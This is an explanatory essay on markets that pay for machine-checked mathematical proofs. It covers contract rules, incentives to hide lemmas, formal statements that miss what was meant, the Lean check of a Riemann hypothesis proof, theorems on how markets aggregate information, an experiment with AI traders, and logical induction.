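1. Anyone can buy or redeem a contract on an obviously true statement, such as 0 = 0, for $1. A contract on an obviously false one, such as 0 = 1, is free.
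2. A trader who proves that two statements are equivalent can exchange a contract on one for a contract on the other.
3. A trader can exchange a contract on A and a contract on B for a contract on "A and B" and a contract on "A or B", or the reverse.

The first two rules are enough to pay for a proof. Anyone who proves C has shown that it is equivalent to 0 = 0, so she can swap her contract on C for one on 0 = 0 and cash that in.

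The third rule, called logical share splitting, never changes the total value of a trader's contracts. If A and B are both false, all four contracts are worthless. If exactly one of them is true, the original pair pays $1, and so does the new pair, through "A or B". If both are true, each pair pays $2.

The rules also let a trader create the matched pairs of contracts used in an ordinary prediction market. She pays $1 for a contract on 0 = 0 and takes a free one on 0 = 1. She swaps the first for "A or not A" and the second for "A and not A", then uses the third rule in reverse to turn these into one contract on A and one on not A.

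Suppose contracts on C trade at 60 cents. Alice's proof of L shows that not-L is equivalent to 0 = 1, so she can create contracts on not-L for free. She sells one to Bob for 20 cents.

| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice creates a contract on not-L and sells it to Bob | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Bob buys a contract on C from another trader | | −$0.60 |
| Bob exchanges C and not-L for "C or not-L" and "C and not-L" | | $0 |
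| Bob proves that L implies C and redeems "C or not-L" | | +$1.00 |
| Total | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The exchange works because "C or not-L" means that L implies C, which Bob can prove. His other contract, on "C and not-L", is worthless because L is true. The 40 cents that he and Alice share come from whoever sold C too cheaply.

Bob doesn't have to trust Alice, or even know whether she has a proof. He collects his dollar whether or not L is true. If Alice were wrong about L but C were still true, his leftover contract would pay him a second dollar.

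The rules don't require an equal split. Bob makes money as long as he pays less than 40 cents for not-L, so the split depends on who has competition. If several people could prove L, they would undercut one another until the price of not-L was close to zero, and Bob would keep nearly everything. If only Alice could prove L and several people could do Bob's part, those people would bid the price up towards 40 cents.

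Proofgold can also pay for intermediate steps, but the sponsor has to know in advance which lemmas will matter. In this market, which nobody appears to have built, the sponsor only has to care about C. The harder requirement is that Bob must notice Alice's offer. A popular conjecture may have an active market, but a technical lemma that Alice thought of last week will have none until she starts one, and perhaps only one person in the world would want to buy. Alice and Bob also have to write their proofs formally, which used to be a serious obstacle, but AI agents now do much of this work.

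### Why traders would hide their proofs

Alice can sell contracts on not-L only while other people think not-L might be true. Once she publishes her proof of L, the price falls to zero and her income stops.

She could make money by publishing instead. If L trades at 80 cents and she has $800, she can buy 1,000 contracts, publish the proof and redeem them for $1,000. But she can earn the same $200 with no money up front by selling 1,000 contracts on not-L at 20 cents, and she can keep selling as long as there are buyers. The market could therefore fill up with statements that trade near $1 but that only a few people can prove.

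The operator sees every proof that a trader uses, so it could publish them. Traders would avoid an operator that published immediately. One suggestion is to wait 10 or 20 years, but that is a long time to withhold a lemma that others could build on. A delay of a few months would do less damage and might be enough for traders, who already risk a rival publishing first.

A second reply is that a reliable price has some value even when the proof behind it is secret. For example, a puzzle with 30 on/off switches has over a billion possible settings. If a market reliably shows whether a solution exists with the first switch off, a solver can leave that switch off if one does and turn it on otherwise. Repeating this for each switch finds a solution with 30 questions. In principle, someone could reconstruct a hidden proof the same way, one symbol at a time. But a real proof may contain millions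 of symbols, and each question would need its own market and traders who knew the answer.

A bounty for a published proof, like Proofgold's, guarantees that the final argument becomes public, but people still have a reason to hide lemmas until they have finished. By contrast, *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name where a user sets a goal, AI agents contribute formal proofs towards it, and each agent can freely reuse what the others have proved. Anthropic's model used this platform for Fermat's Last Theorem. A single sponsor that runs all the agents doesn't need to buy lemmas from them, so a market in unfinished proofs is more useful when competing strangers hold the missing pieces.

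### Subsidies that pay for no proof

A sponsor who wants a proof of C has to put money into the market. Selling contracts on C and on not-C for, say, a combined 99 cents is an obvious way to do this, but it fails because anyone can buy one of each and return the pair to the operator for $1. A program could do this 100,000 times and take $1,000 without proving anything.

The sponsor might instead sell only contracts on C. Suppose they trade at 50 cents, and a mathematician could buy 100 of them and prove C in an hour. She would make $50, which is not enough if she values the hour at $55. If the sponsor brings the price down to 40 cents, the profit rises to $60 and the work becomes worthwhile. The sponsor has to sell enough contracts to hold the price there against speculators who would buy at 40 cents and resell at 50. Selling these contracts is also a bet against C, so the sponsor's money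 rewards only a proof, not a disproof.

Another proposal is to sell two contracts, one that pays if C has a proof and one that pays if not-C has a proof. A trader who buys both can't return them for $1, since neither statement may have a proof. No one can collect until someone settles the question. One remaining loophole is that a trader might prove that a proof exists without producing it.

Hanson's logarithmic market maker handles a single statement more simply. Its prices for C and not-C always add up to $1, so buying both earns nothing. The sponsor doesn't have to guess whether C will be proved or disproved, because the market maker pays for either result. With b = $1,000 and C at 60 cents, someone who proves C and moves the price to $1 earns $511, and someone who disproves it earns $916.

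The problem returns when the sponsor runs separate market makers for related statements. If C trades at 60 cents while "C or D" trades at 50, a trader can sell the first and buy the second for a safe profit of 10 cents, because C implies "C or D". The sponsor then pays for a one-line proof. She could avoid this by using one program to keep all the prices consistent, but the computation needed grows very quickly with the number of statements.

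### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A proof checker can verify that a file proves the statement in it, but not that the statement is what the sponsor meant.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's standard symbol for the natural numbers includes zero. A sponsor who uses it and forgets to exclude zero has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the statement as well-formed. If she opened a market on it, anyone who noticed the error could buy "not C", submit that one-line counterexample and take the money of everyone who had bet on the theorem.

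In Proofgold, one class of random statements concerned algebraic structures called loops, but the definition did not require a loop to contain its identity element. This mistake made the negation of every statement in the class easy to prove. A developer used it to collect the bounties, then put them on corrected versions of the statements. Under the network's rules, a less scrupulous user could have kept the money.

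Other mismatches make a statement true but too weak. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960. Its Lean file covers only a corollary, so it doesn't show whether the proof of the conjecture is right. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a sponsor who paid automatically for any accepted file would have paid for the corollary instead of the conjecture.

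An expert can usually spot such a mismatch by reading a few lines, but this is much harder when the statement depends on many new definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the standard library that human experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof makes it unlikely that the statement is accidentally false, but it is weaker evidence that the statement is not accidentally too easy.

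Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on open problems, shows how the problem grows with scale. Its slogan is that "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts". In late November 2026 the site listed 57,410 open problems, only 1,939 of which had a Lean statement. It had accepted 368 proofs, mostly of known results, and counted no open problems as solved. By 1 December news stories were reporting 2,616 solved problems. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo replied the next day on his blog, in Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), that thousands of accepted proofs still needed human judgement and that many had already turned out to address the wrong question. He gives no examples or exact count, so the size of the problem is unclear, but accepted proofs and answered questions should be counted separately.

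A sponsor can reduce the risk by offering a bounty for errors in the statement before she offers one for a proof. Checking a statement takes far less work than proving it, so the first bounty can be small. She also has to say in advance what happens if someone finds a mistake later. Conjectures.io makes the Lean text final and shows it to solvers, which avoids disputes but may leave the sponsor with a proof she didn't want. If she instead reserves the right to cancel a faulty contract, traders again depend on her judgement.

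### How the Lean community checked the Riemann proof

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. A week later, those questions came up for the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each one.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the intended one? | Alpöge proved the version in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
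| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools found that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's version. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it. |

Using several checkers matters because any one of them may have bugs. Buzzard notes that Lean itself had a soundness bug, which could have let it accept a false proof. A market that relied on a single checker would reward anyone who found such a bug, and AI agents are good at finding them. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original files contained malicious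 code.

The statement was the easy part in this case because Mathlib already contained it. Sponsors who want automatic settlement are better off choosing statements that experts wrote and checked before anyone had money at stake.

### Why the Clay Institute has not paid

A contract that paid on a machine-checked proof could have settled within about a day of Alpöge's announcement. The million-dollar prize will take years. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, a solution has to meet four conditions:

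- a suitable refereed journal or similar outlet has published it;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it;
- it answers the question in the official description of the problem.

The Institute judges acceptance by evidence such as articles, conferences and awards. It then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts, to examine the solution in detail.

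Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had not written a conventional paper when he announced the proof, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. The two-year waiting period starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes the solution. Even if one had published it in early December 2026, the Institute could not pay before December 2028. A contract on whether it will pay by the end of 2027 should therefore trade close to zero. The remaining risk for a seller is that the Institute changes its rules, which it can do at any time.

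The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) doesn't dispute the proof. It calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and looks forward to "a rigorous human understanding". The Institute acknowledges that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintains that their principles still hold because the prize depends on understanding as well as correctness.

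The rules also cover who deserves the money, which no proof checker can settle. The Institute gives special attention to whether a solution depends on earlier published ideas, and it can give the people who had them a share of the prize. This partly answers Alice's worry about publishing her lemma, but she would have to rely on the discretion of the Institute, which keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years and does not have to explain its decisions.

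### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A market that pays for any valid proof gives solvers no reason to write one that people can follow. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Association for Human Mathematics, complains that no human can reasonably claim to understand Alpöge's proof or to be responsible for it. It also complains that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. The second complaint is weak, because several independent checkers provide much more assurance than reading a long conventional proof does. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the result.

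The complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss, and the Clay Institute evidently shares it. How much understanding matters depends on what the sponsor wants. The mathematician Thomas Hales, who led the project to formalise his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. A sponsor who needs to know whether a piece of software is safe may be content with a proof that no one has read, but one who paid for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the hope of new ideas about prime numbers would not be.

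A sponsor who wants both a machine-checked proof and a readable explanation can split the prize. She might pay half as soon as independent checkers accept a proof, and half for an account that specialists can follow. A panel would have to judge the account, but its job would be easier than an ordinary referee's because the theorem would already be certain. If the writer attached a short Lean proof to each lemma in the account, the panel would only have to judge whether the explanation was clear.

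## How a market combines what different traders know

A trader with a machine-checked proof can redeem a contract whatever anyone else knows. Most evidence about a claim is weaker than a proof, and different traders hold different parts of it. Traders who never speak to each other have to infer what the others know from the price.

### Two traders with one bit each

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. A sponsor uses Hanson's logarithmic market maker to offer a contract that pays $1 if both wrote 1. The price opens at 25 cents. Alice trades first, and each moves the price to their own estimate of the probability that the contract pays.

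| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Price after Alice trades | Price after Bob trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 1 | 0 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 0 | 1 or 0 | $0 | $0 |

If Alice has a 1, the contract pays whenever Bob has one too, so she raises the price to 50 cents. Bob can infer that her bit is 1, because she would have pushed the price to zero if it were 0. He then knows both bits and moves the price to the correct value.

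A different contract pays if exactly one bit is 1, and it also opens at 50 cents. If Alice has a 1, the contract pays when Bob has a 0, and if she has a 0, it pays when Bob has a 1. Either way the chance is 50%, so she leaves the price alone and Bob learns nothing. By the same reasoning, he leaves it alone too. The price stays at 50 cents forever, although Alice and Bob could work out whether the contract pays by telling each other their bits.

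This failure depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin had a 60% chance of landing on 1, Alice would move the price to 40 cents when she had a 1 and to 60 cents when she had a 0, and Bob could read her bit from the price. But if the chance were 50.1%, her two prices would be 49.9 and 50.1 cents, and Bob could not tell them apart on an exchange that trades in whole cents.

Bob also has to know what Alice believed before she traded. Suppose he thinks both coins favour 1 by 60% to 40% and assumes Alice agrees, but she thinks his coin favours 0 by the same margin. Alice has a 1 and raises the price to 60 cents. Bob concludes that she has a 0 and moves the price all the way to the wrong answer. Alice accepts the new price because she assumes he inferred her coin correctly.

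### Which contracts reach the right price

Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, worked out which contracts avoid getting stuck. In their model, n traders hold one bit each and share the same prior beliefs about all the bits. In every round, each trader bids what she thinks the contract is worth, and everyone sees the average bid. The price is certain to reach the truth, whatever the shared prior, only if the payoff is a weighted threshold function. This means that there are fixed weights w1 to wn for which the contract pays exactly when

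w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn ≥ 1

where x1 to xn are the bits. "Both bits are 1" fits this form with weights of 1/2, as does "at least two of three referees approve". "Exactly one bit is 1" does not. Each weight would have to be at least 1, because the contract pays when only that bit is 1. The two weights would then add up to at least 2, so the contract would also have to pay when both bits are 1.

The price of a threshold contract can't get stuck between zero and $1. If it did, no trader's estimate could depend on her own bit, because otherwise her bid would reveal it. Each bit would then equal 1 equally often in the remaining cases where the contract pays and in those where it doesn't, so the weighted sum of the bits would have the same average in both groups. But the sum is at least 1 whenever the contract pays and below 1 whenever it doesn't, so the averages must differ. For any other payoff,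 Feigenbaum and colleagues construct a prior under which everyone bids 50 cents forever.

They also show how many rounds of trading a threshold contract can need. Each new price gives the traders one linear equation in the unknown bits, so a market with n traders never needs more than n rounds. In their slowest example, the traders hold the digits of two binary numbers, and the contract pays if the sum overflows. This can take n/2 rounds, so a market with 20 traders may need 10 rounds or more, but never more than 20.

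The model assumes exact prices and unlimited credit, and it requires everyone to trade in every round. It also assumes that traders bid honestly, without considering how a bid might affect later rounds. Feigenbaum and colleagues do not claim that rational traders would behave this way.

### Traders who plan ahead

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) drops the assumption that traders bid honestly. Its traders know that their trades move the price, and they may bluff when bluffing is profitable. The paper calls a contract non-separable if, under some shared prior, all traders value it at the same amount whatever they have seen, even though its true value may differ. The contract that pays if exactly one of two bits is 1 is an example, since both traders value it at 50 cents whichever bit they see. All other contracts are separable.

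He proves that the price of a separable contract converges in every equilibrium to the value that the traders' pooled information would give. If the price settled at any other value, at least one trader would expect to profit by moving it, so she would not leave it there. For a non-separable contract, there is at least one prior and equilibrium for which the price does not converge to the pooled-information value.

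Separable contracts include any that pay in exactly one state of the world and any that pay when the sum of the traders' signals passes a threshold. When each trader holds a single bit, the separable contracts are the same as Feigenbaum and colleagues' threshold contracts, so in that setting strategic behaviour doesn't change which contracts let the market combine the traders' information.

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders are risk-neutral and share a prior. It also assumes that they can make infinitely many trades before the deadline, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the price after ten trades. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that the price of a separable contract can fail to reach the contract's true value if some traders can't put a precise probability on the outcome and dislike that uncertainty. The final price can then depend on the market maker's starting price.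 Their experiment with human traders supported both predictions.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that separability can also disappear after a small change in what the traders know. In their model, traders can buy additional information in every period. As its cost falls, nearly all contracts reach the right price, whatever the traders knew at the start. For a given contract the change is sudden, so a slightly cheaper check could be enough to correct a stuck price.

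The two-bit example suggests why. If the market maker's scale b is 100, anyone who learned both bits while the price was stuck at 50 cents would make $69.31. The price would therefore stay stuck only if learning the other bit cost more than that.

### Adding a second contract

A sponsor can often fix a stuck market by adding another contract. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes an analyst in Washington and a voter in Iowa who trade on whether a candidate will become president. The voter knows whether the candidate will win Iowa's caucus, an early vote in choosing the party's nominee. The analyst knows whether the candidate's result in Iowa will match the result of the general election, but not what either will be. Each values the election contract at 50 cents, so its price never moves. If the sponsor adds a contract on the Iowa caucus, the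 voter's trades change its price, and the analyst can use that change to correct the price of the election contract.

A sponsor who offered one contract for every combination of facts would always learn what the traders know, but 20 yes-or-no facts would require more than a million contracts. A sponsor who knows which trader holds which information needs only one well-designed contract. For Alice and Bob, that contract could pay 67 cents if Alice's bit is 1, plus 33 cents if Bob's bit is 1. The price would settle at zero, 33 cents, 67 cents or $1, and a price of 33 or 67 cents would mean that exactly one bit is 1.

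Few people would want to trade such an odd contract, so sponsors would probably prefer to choose a few natural ones from a list. But finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every long list.

### When traders gain by waiting

Traders may have a reason to delay the correct price, even if the market will eventually reach it. In the earlier contract on both bits being 1, with b = 100, suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice reports honestly on her first turn, she makes $21.58 on average and Bob makes $34.66, because he can combine her bit with his. If she skips her first turn and Bob infers nothing from that, their average profits are swapped. Waiting is better for her whichever bit she has.

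With other kinds of information, traders race to trade first. Suppose a proof has a 50% chance of being valid and two people read it. Each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first to trade makes $19.27 on average and the second makes $12.65, because the price already reflects much of what the second reader has found.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a general account of this difference. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are probably substitutes. Signals are complements if each is worth more once the other is known. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close.

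Traders rush to reveal their signals in every equilibrium if the signals are substitutes, and delay as long as they can if the signals are complements. The theorem requires a strong form of each property, which must hold for partial hints as well as whole signals. If the signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which every trader reports immediately. A sponsor can't always solve this by changing the payment formula, since Chen and Waggoner find that some signals cannot be made into substitutes.

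With a logarithmic market maker, traders' signals are substitutes if they are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed, like the verdicts of two readers whose mistakes are unrelated. Ban credits a 2010 paper by Yiling Chen and co-authors with showing that traders with such signals report honestly at their first opportunity. Signals are complements if they are independent before the outcome is known, as with two coin tosses. In 2013 Gao, Zhang and Chen showed that each trader then holds back until every rival who will finish earlier has made a last trade. Ostrovsky reports that Dimitrov and Sami found that if signals are complements and trading never has to stop, no equilibrium is guaranteed to resolve all the uncertainty after any finite number of trades.

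Ban gives an example in which an expert should keep quiet. She and the public are trying to find a number. Each signal is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal chances, so anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the exact answer. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If she publishes Sunday's signal, the public has a 50% chance of finding the number on Monday, and she has only a 25% chance of announcing it on Tuesday. If she says nothing, her chance of announcing it rises to 75%.

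Ban's preferred remedy is to reduce the reward for later reports. He proves that a steep enough reduction makes traders report promptly and honestly under mild conditions, unless their signals are perfectly correlated given the outcome, as they are in the example above. The reduction may have to be large. In the two-bit market, a simple cut to Alice's payment for a late trade would have to be almost 60% before she preferred to report immediately when her bit is 1.

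### A proof whose lemmas different people understand

None of these papers discusses mathematical proofs, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose a proof depends on three lemmas, a different specialist can check each one, and the proof is valid only if all three hold. A contract on its validity is a threshold contract with weights of 1/3, so the price should eventually reflect what all three specialists know. The difficulty is timing. If each lemma independently has a 90% chance of holding, the contract opens at about 73 cents, and with b = 100 the average profits are:

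| Order of trading | Price if every lemma so far holds | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | $0.81 | $14.67 |
| Second specialist | $0.90 | $17.43 |
| Third specialist | $1 | $26.33 |

The specialists' knowledge is complementary, so each prefers to trade last. An observer who saw a steady price of 73 cents could not tell whether nobody had checked the proof or three people had checked it and were waiting to trade.

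The sponsor could avoid this by finding two specialists for each lemma. The second to trade on a lemma earns nothing for it, so they would race to trade first. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that such competition may reduce strategic behaviour. But competing for one reward may discourage both specialists from checking, as it does with bounties.

Separate contracts on the three lemmas would also help. Each specialist could make $32.51 on average from her own lemma, and she would gain nothing by waiting for news about the others. The sponsor's average cost would rise from about $58 to $98, but the sponsor could also see from the prices which lemma had failed. The market in unfinished proofs would also let traders combine such contracts.

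Some errors behave more like the contract on exactly one bit. Suppose two people each know whether their half of a long calculation contains a sign error. Two errors cancel out, so the final sign is wrong only if exactly one half has an error. If each half had a 50% chance of containing one, a contract that the final sign is right would stay at 50 cents, because neither person's knowledge alone would change the odds. At a more realistic 10%, the contract would open at 82 cents. The first person to trade would raise the price to 90 cents if they had found no error and lower it to 10 cents if they had found one, so the other person could tell which had happened.

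Limited budgets weaken such signals but don't necessarily hide them. In the three-lemma market, a specialist who finds that her lemma fails wants to push the price to zero. If she can afford to lose only $50, she must stop at about 44 cents. The other specialists can still infer that something is wrong, because someone whose lemma held would have raised the price. They would be less sure if the market also included people trading on rumours.

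The analysis changes if a trader can affect the outcome. Nobody can make an invalid argument valid by trading on it, but a specialist may be able to decide whether a gap gets repaired by a certain date. If a contract depends on whether the repair is published by then, she could bet that it won't be and then withhold it.

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, study a similar conflict. Two colleagues decide how hard to work on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. If working hard brings its own gain or loss within a suitable range, the market doesn't change how hard they work, and they report honestly. If it brings neither, they may slack off and mislead each other. A sponsor might therefore pay separately for the repair, through a bounty. The model offers limited guidance on how large that payment should be, because it has only two traders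 and at most four rounds, and each trader assumes that the other thinks only about the current round.

### AI traders with split information

The theorems assume that traders can work out what others know from the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with AI models. Each market had three traders and three yes-or-no signals, which each had a 50% chance of being yes. The traders took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker for three, six or nine rounds. Galanis gave them the signals for free and told them how the signals determined the payoff.

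In three of the four versions, each trader saw one signal. In the hardest version, each trader saw the other two traders' signals but not their own. All the contracts were separable, so rational traders should have reached the right price in every version. The table shows what the price would be after each of the first three trades if the traders reasoned perfectly. It also shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth for the four most capable teams in January 2026 and for the four teams of newer models in April.

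| Version | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Prices under perfect reasoning | January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 22% | 17% |

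In the very hard version, a trader has to learn from a price that does not move. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price at 0.50, which shows that she did not see two noes. The second also sees two yeses and leaves the price there. The third sees two yeses as well, and has to consider what the second trader would have done if her own signal were no. He would have seen one yes and one no, and he would have known that his own signal was yes, because otherwise the first trader would have seen two noes. He would therefore have raised the price to 1. Since he didn't, the third trader's signal must be yes, so all three are yes and the contract is worthless.

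The January experiment covered 3,500 markets and eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The April experiment added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the very hard version, the newer models ended up confidently wrong in 10% of markets, compared with 30% for the full set of January teams. But 66% of the newer models' markets ended near 0.50, compared with 38% for the January teams, because the newer models avoided bad bets without working out the answer.

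Letting traders post public comments had no significant effect on accuracy, although three honest comments would have settled the question. The traders wrote about 84 words in private notes for every 40 they posted publicly. They also didn't follow the incentives to wait that the theory describes. They were more likely to reveal their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even when they knew theirs would last nine rounds. Traders whose last turn came in any other round were not clearly more honest on that turn, even though they had nothing to lose by being honest.

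The difficulty levels are hard to compare because each version used only one set of actual signals. A tendency to drift towards a high price would therefore look like success in the hard version and failure in the very hard one. Galanis found this pattern among the weakest models, whose prices drifted towards 0.75 in both. AI companies have released stronger models since April, so the result for the very hard version may already be out of date.

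Human traders also often fall short of the theory. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

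## Pricing statements that may never be settled

The AI traders in Galanis's experiment knew that every contract would pay $1 or nothing when trading ended. Some claims have no guaranteed settlement date, because years of searching may turn up neither a proof nor a counterexample. The price of such a claim must be anchored by something other than the final payment.

### Four kinds of statement

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) sorts claims by whether events or calculations will eventually settle them.

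| When the answer appears | Mathematical example | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| By a known time, either way | The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 | It will rain in London on Monday |
| Only if the statement is true | Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes | Bob will die |
| Only if the statement is false | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Bob is immortal |
| Perhaps never, either way | For every number, there is a larger pair of twin primes | It will always rain again in London |

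Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 101 and 103. Neither finding another pair nor finding a long gap settles whether there are infinitely many pairs. Likewise, neither a rainy day nor a drought can settle whether it will always rain again in London.

An ordinary prediction market can price the claim that it will rain on Monday. A contract on Bob's death can pay $1 when he dies. For a bet that he is immortal, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a contract that pays $1 immediately, which the holder must return if he dies. The prices of both contracts on Bob also depend on interest rates. If everyone is certain that Bob will die in exactly 50 years and money earns 3% a year, the first contract is worth 23 cents today and the second is worth 77 cents, which could be misread as a 77% chance that he is immortal. The operator could correct this by adding interest to whatever the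 holder receives or returns.

Proofs can settle mathematical statements of any kind, because they don't have to check cases one at a time, but they can't settle every statement. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. If contracts pay only when someone submits a proof, neither the contract on such a statement nor the one on its negation will ever pay. A trader who knew this would value both contracts at zero, even though either the statement or its negation is true. Bets on whether someone will have a proof by a given time, such as those in *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), always settle, but they settle only a narrower question.

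### Logical induction as a market of programs

Ordinary probability theory gives little help with uncertainty about a calculation. Under its rules, a reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A if A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who introduced the logarithmic scoring rule, had recognised this problem by 1950.

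*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, stated as a rule for a market that runs entirely inside a computer. Each day the market sets a price for every sentence in a formal language, and traders respond to the prices. Each trader is an "efficient" program, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A proof enumerator settles contracts by listing more and more theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

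The rule, called the logical induction criterion, is that no efficient trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the contract on 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one every day. If the enumerator lists the statement on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. Its ten contracts are now worth $1 each, so it is $5 ahead. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, so the market breaks the rule.

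Traders can also profit from contracts that never pay. Suppose that neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. A trader buys ten contracts on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the enumerator lists "A or B", at least one must be true, so the contracts are together worth at least $10 under the criterion. A trader who could keep making this purchase would gain without limit. The prices of statements that no proof will ever settle must therefore still be consistent with each other.

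Setting such prices is difficult because traders react to them. For example, the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then make no trade at some price in between, so there is always a price at which the market balances.

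"Logical Induction" proves that a program can satisfy the criterion. Each day the program adds another trader from a list of all the efficient ones, holds every trader to a budget and pools their orders. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. The amount the pool can gain each day shrinks so quickly that the total stays limited. If any single trader could gain without limit, the pool could too, so no trader can.

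### Provability induction

One consequence of the criterion is a theorem called provability induction. Let φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on be a sequence of theorems, and suppose that a program can write down φn in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If Pn(φn) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, then

Pn(φn) → 1 as n → ∞

So only finitely many of the theorems can trade more than 10 cents below $1 on their own day, and the same is true for any other margin. For a sequence of statements that all have disproofs, the price tends to zero in the same way.

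The proofs can be much longer than anything the enumerator has reached. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. The statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write, and anyone can prove it by running the program. If the run takes 10^n days, the enumerator won't confirm the 20th statement for 10^20 days. Yet the price of the nth statement on day n tends to $1, so later statements are priced near $1 long before they are proved, and the delay grows with n.

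To see why, suppose instead that the price of the nth theorem on day n fell below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one contract the first time this happened, wait for the enumerator to list the theorem, and make at least 10 cents. It could then wait for the next bargain and repeat. Since it never holds more than one unsettled contract, it never risks more than 90 cents, but its profits grow without limit. The trader doesn't have to find any proofs. It only has to write each statement down in time to buy the contract, which is why the sequence must be easy to generate. (The full proof also makes the trader's orders gradual and allows for the time it needs to check the enumerator's list.)

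Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose results often came without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe the next one before checking it. A claimer's record could support the price of her new claims in the same way, but provability induction applies only if all of them are theorems. If some are false and no efficient trader can find a pattern in which ones, then by a related result the price tends to the long-run share that are true. If 5% of a claimer's results failed unpredictably, new ones would trade near 95 cents.

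### No date for a single theorem

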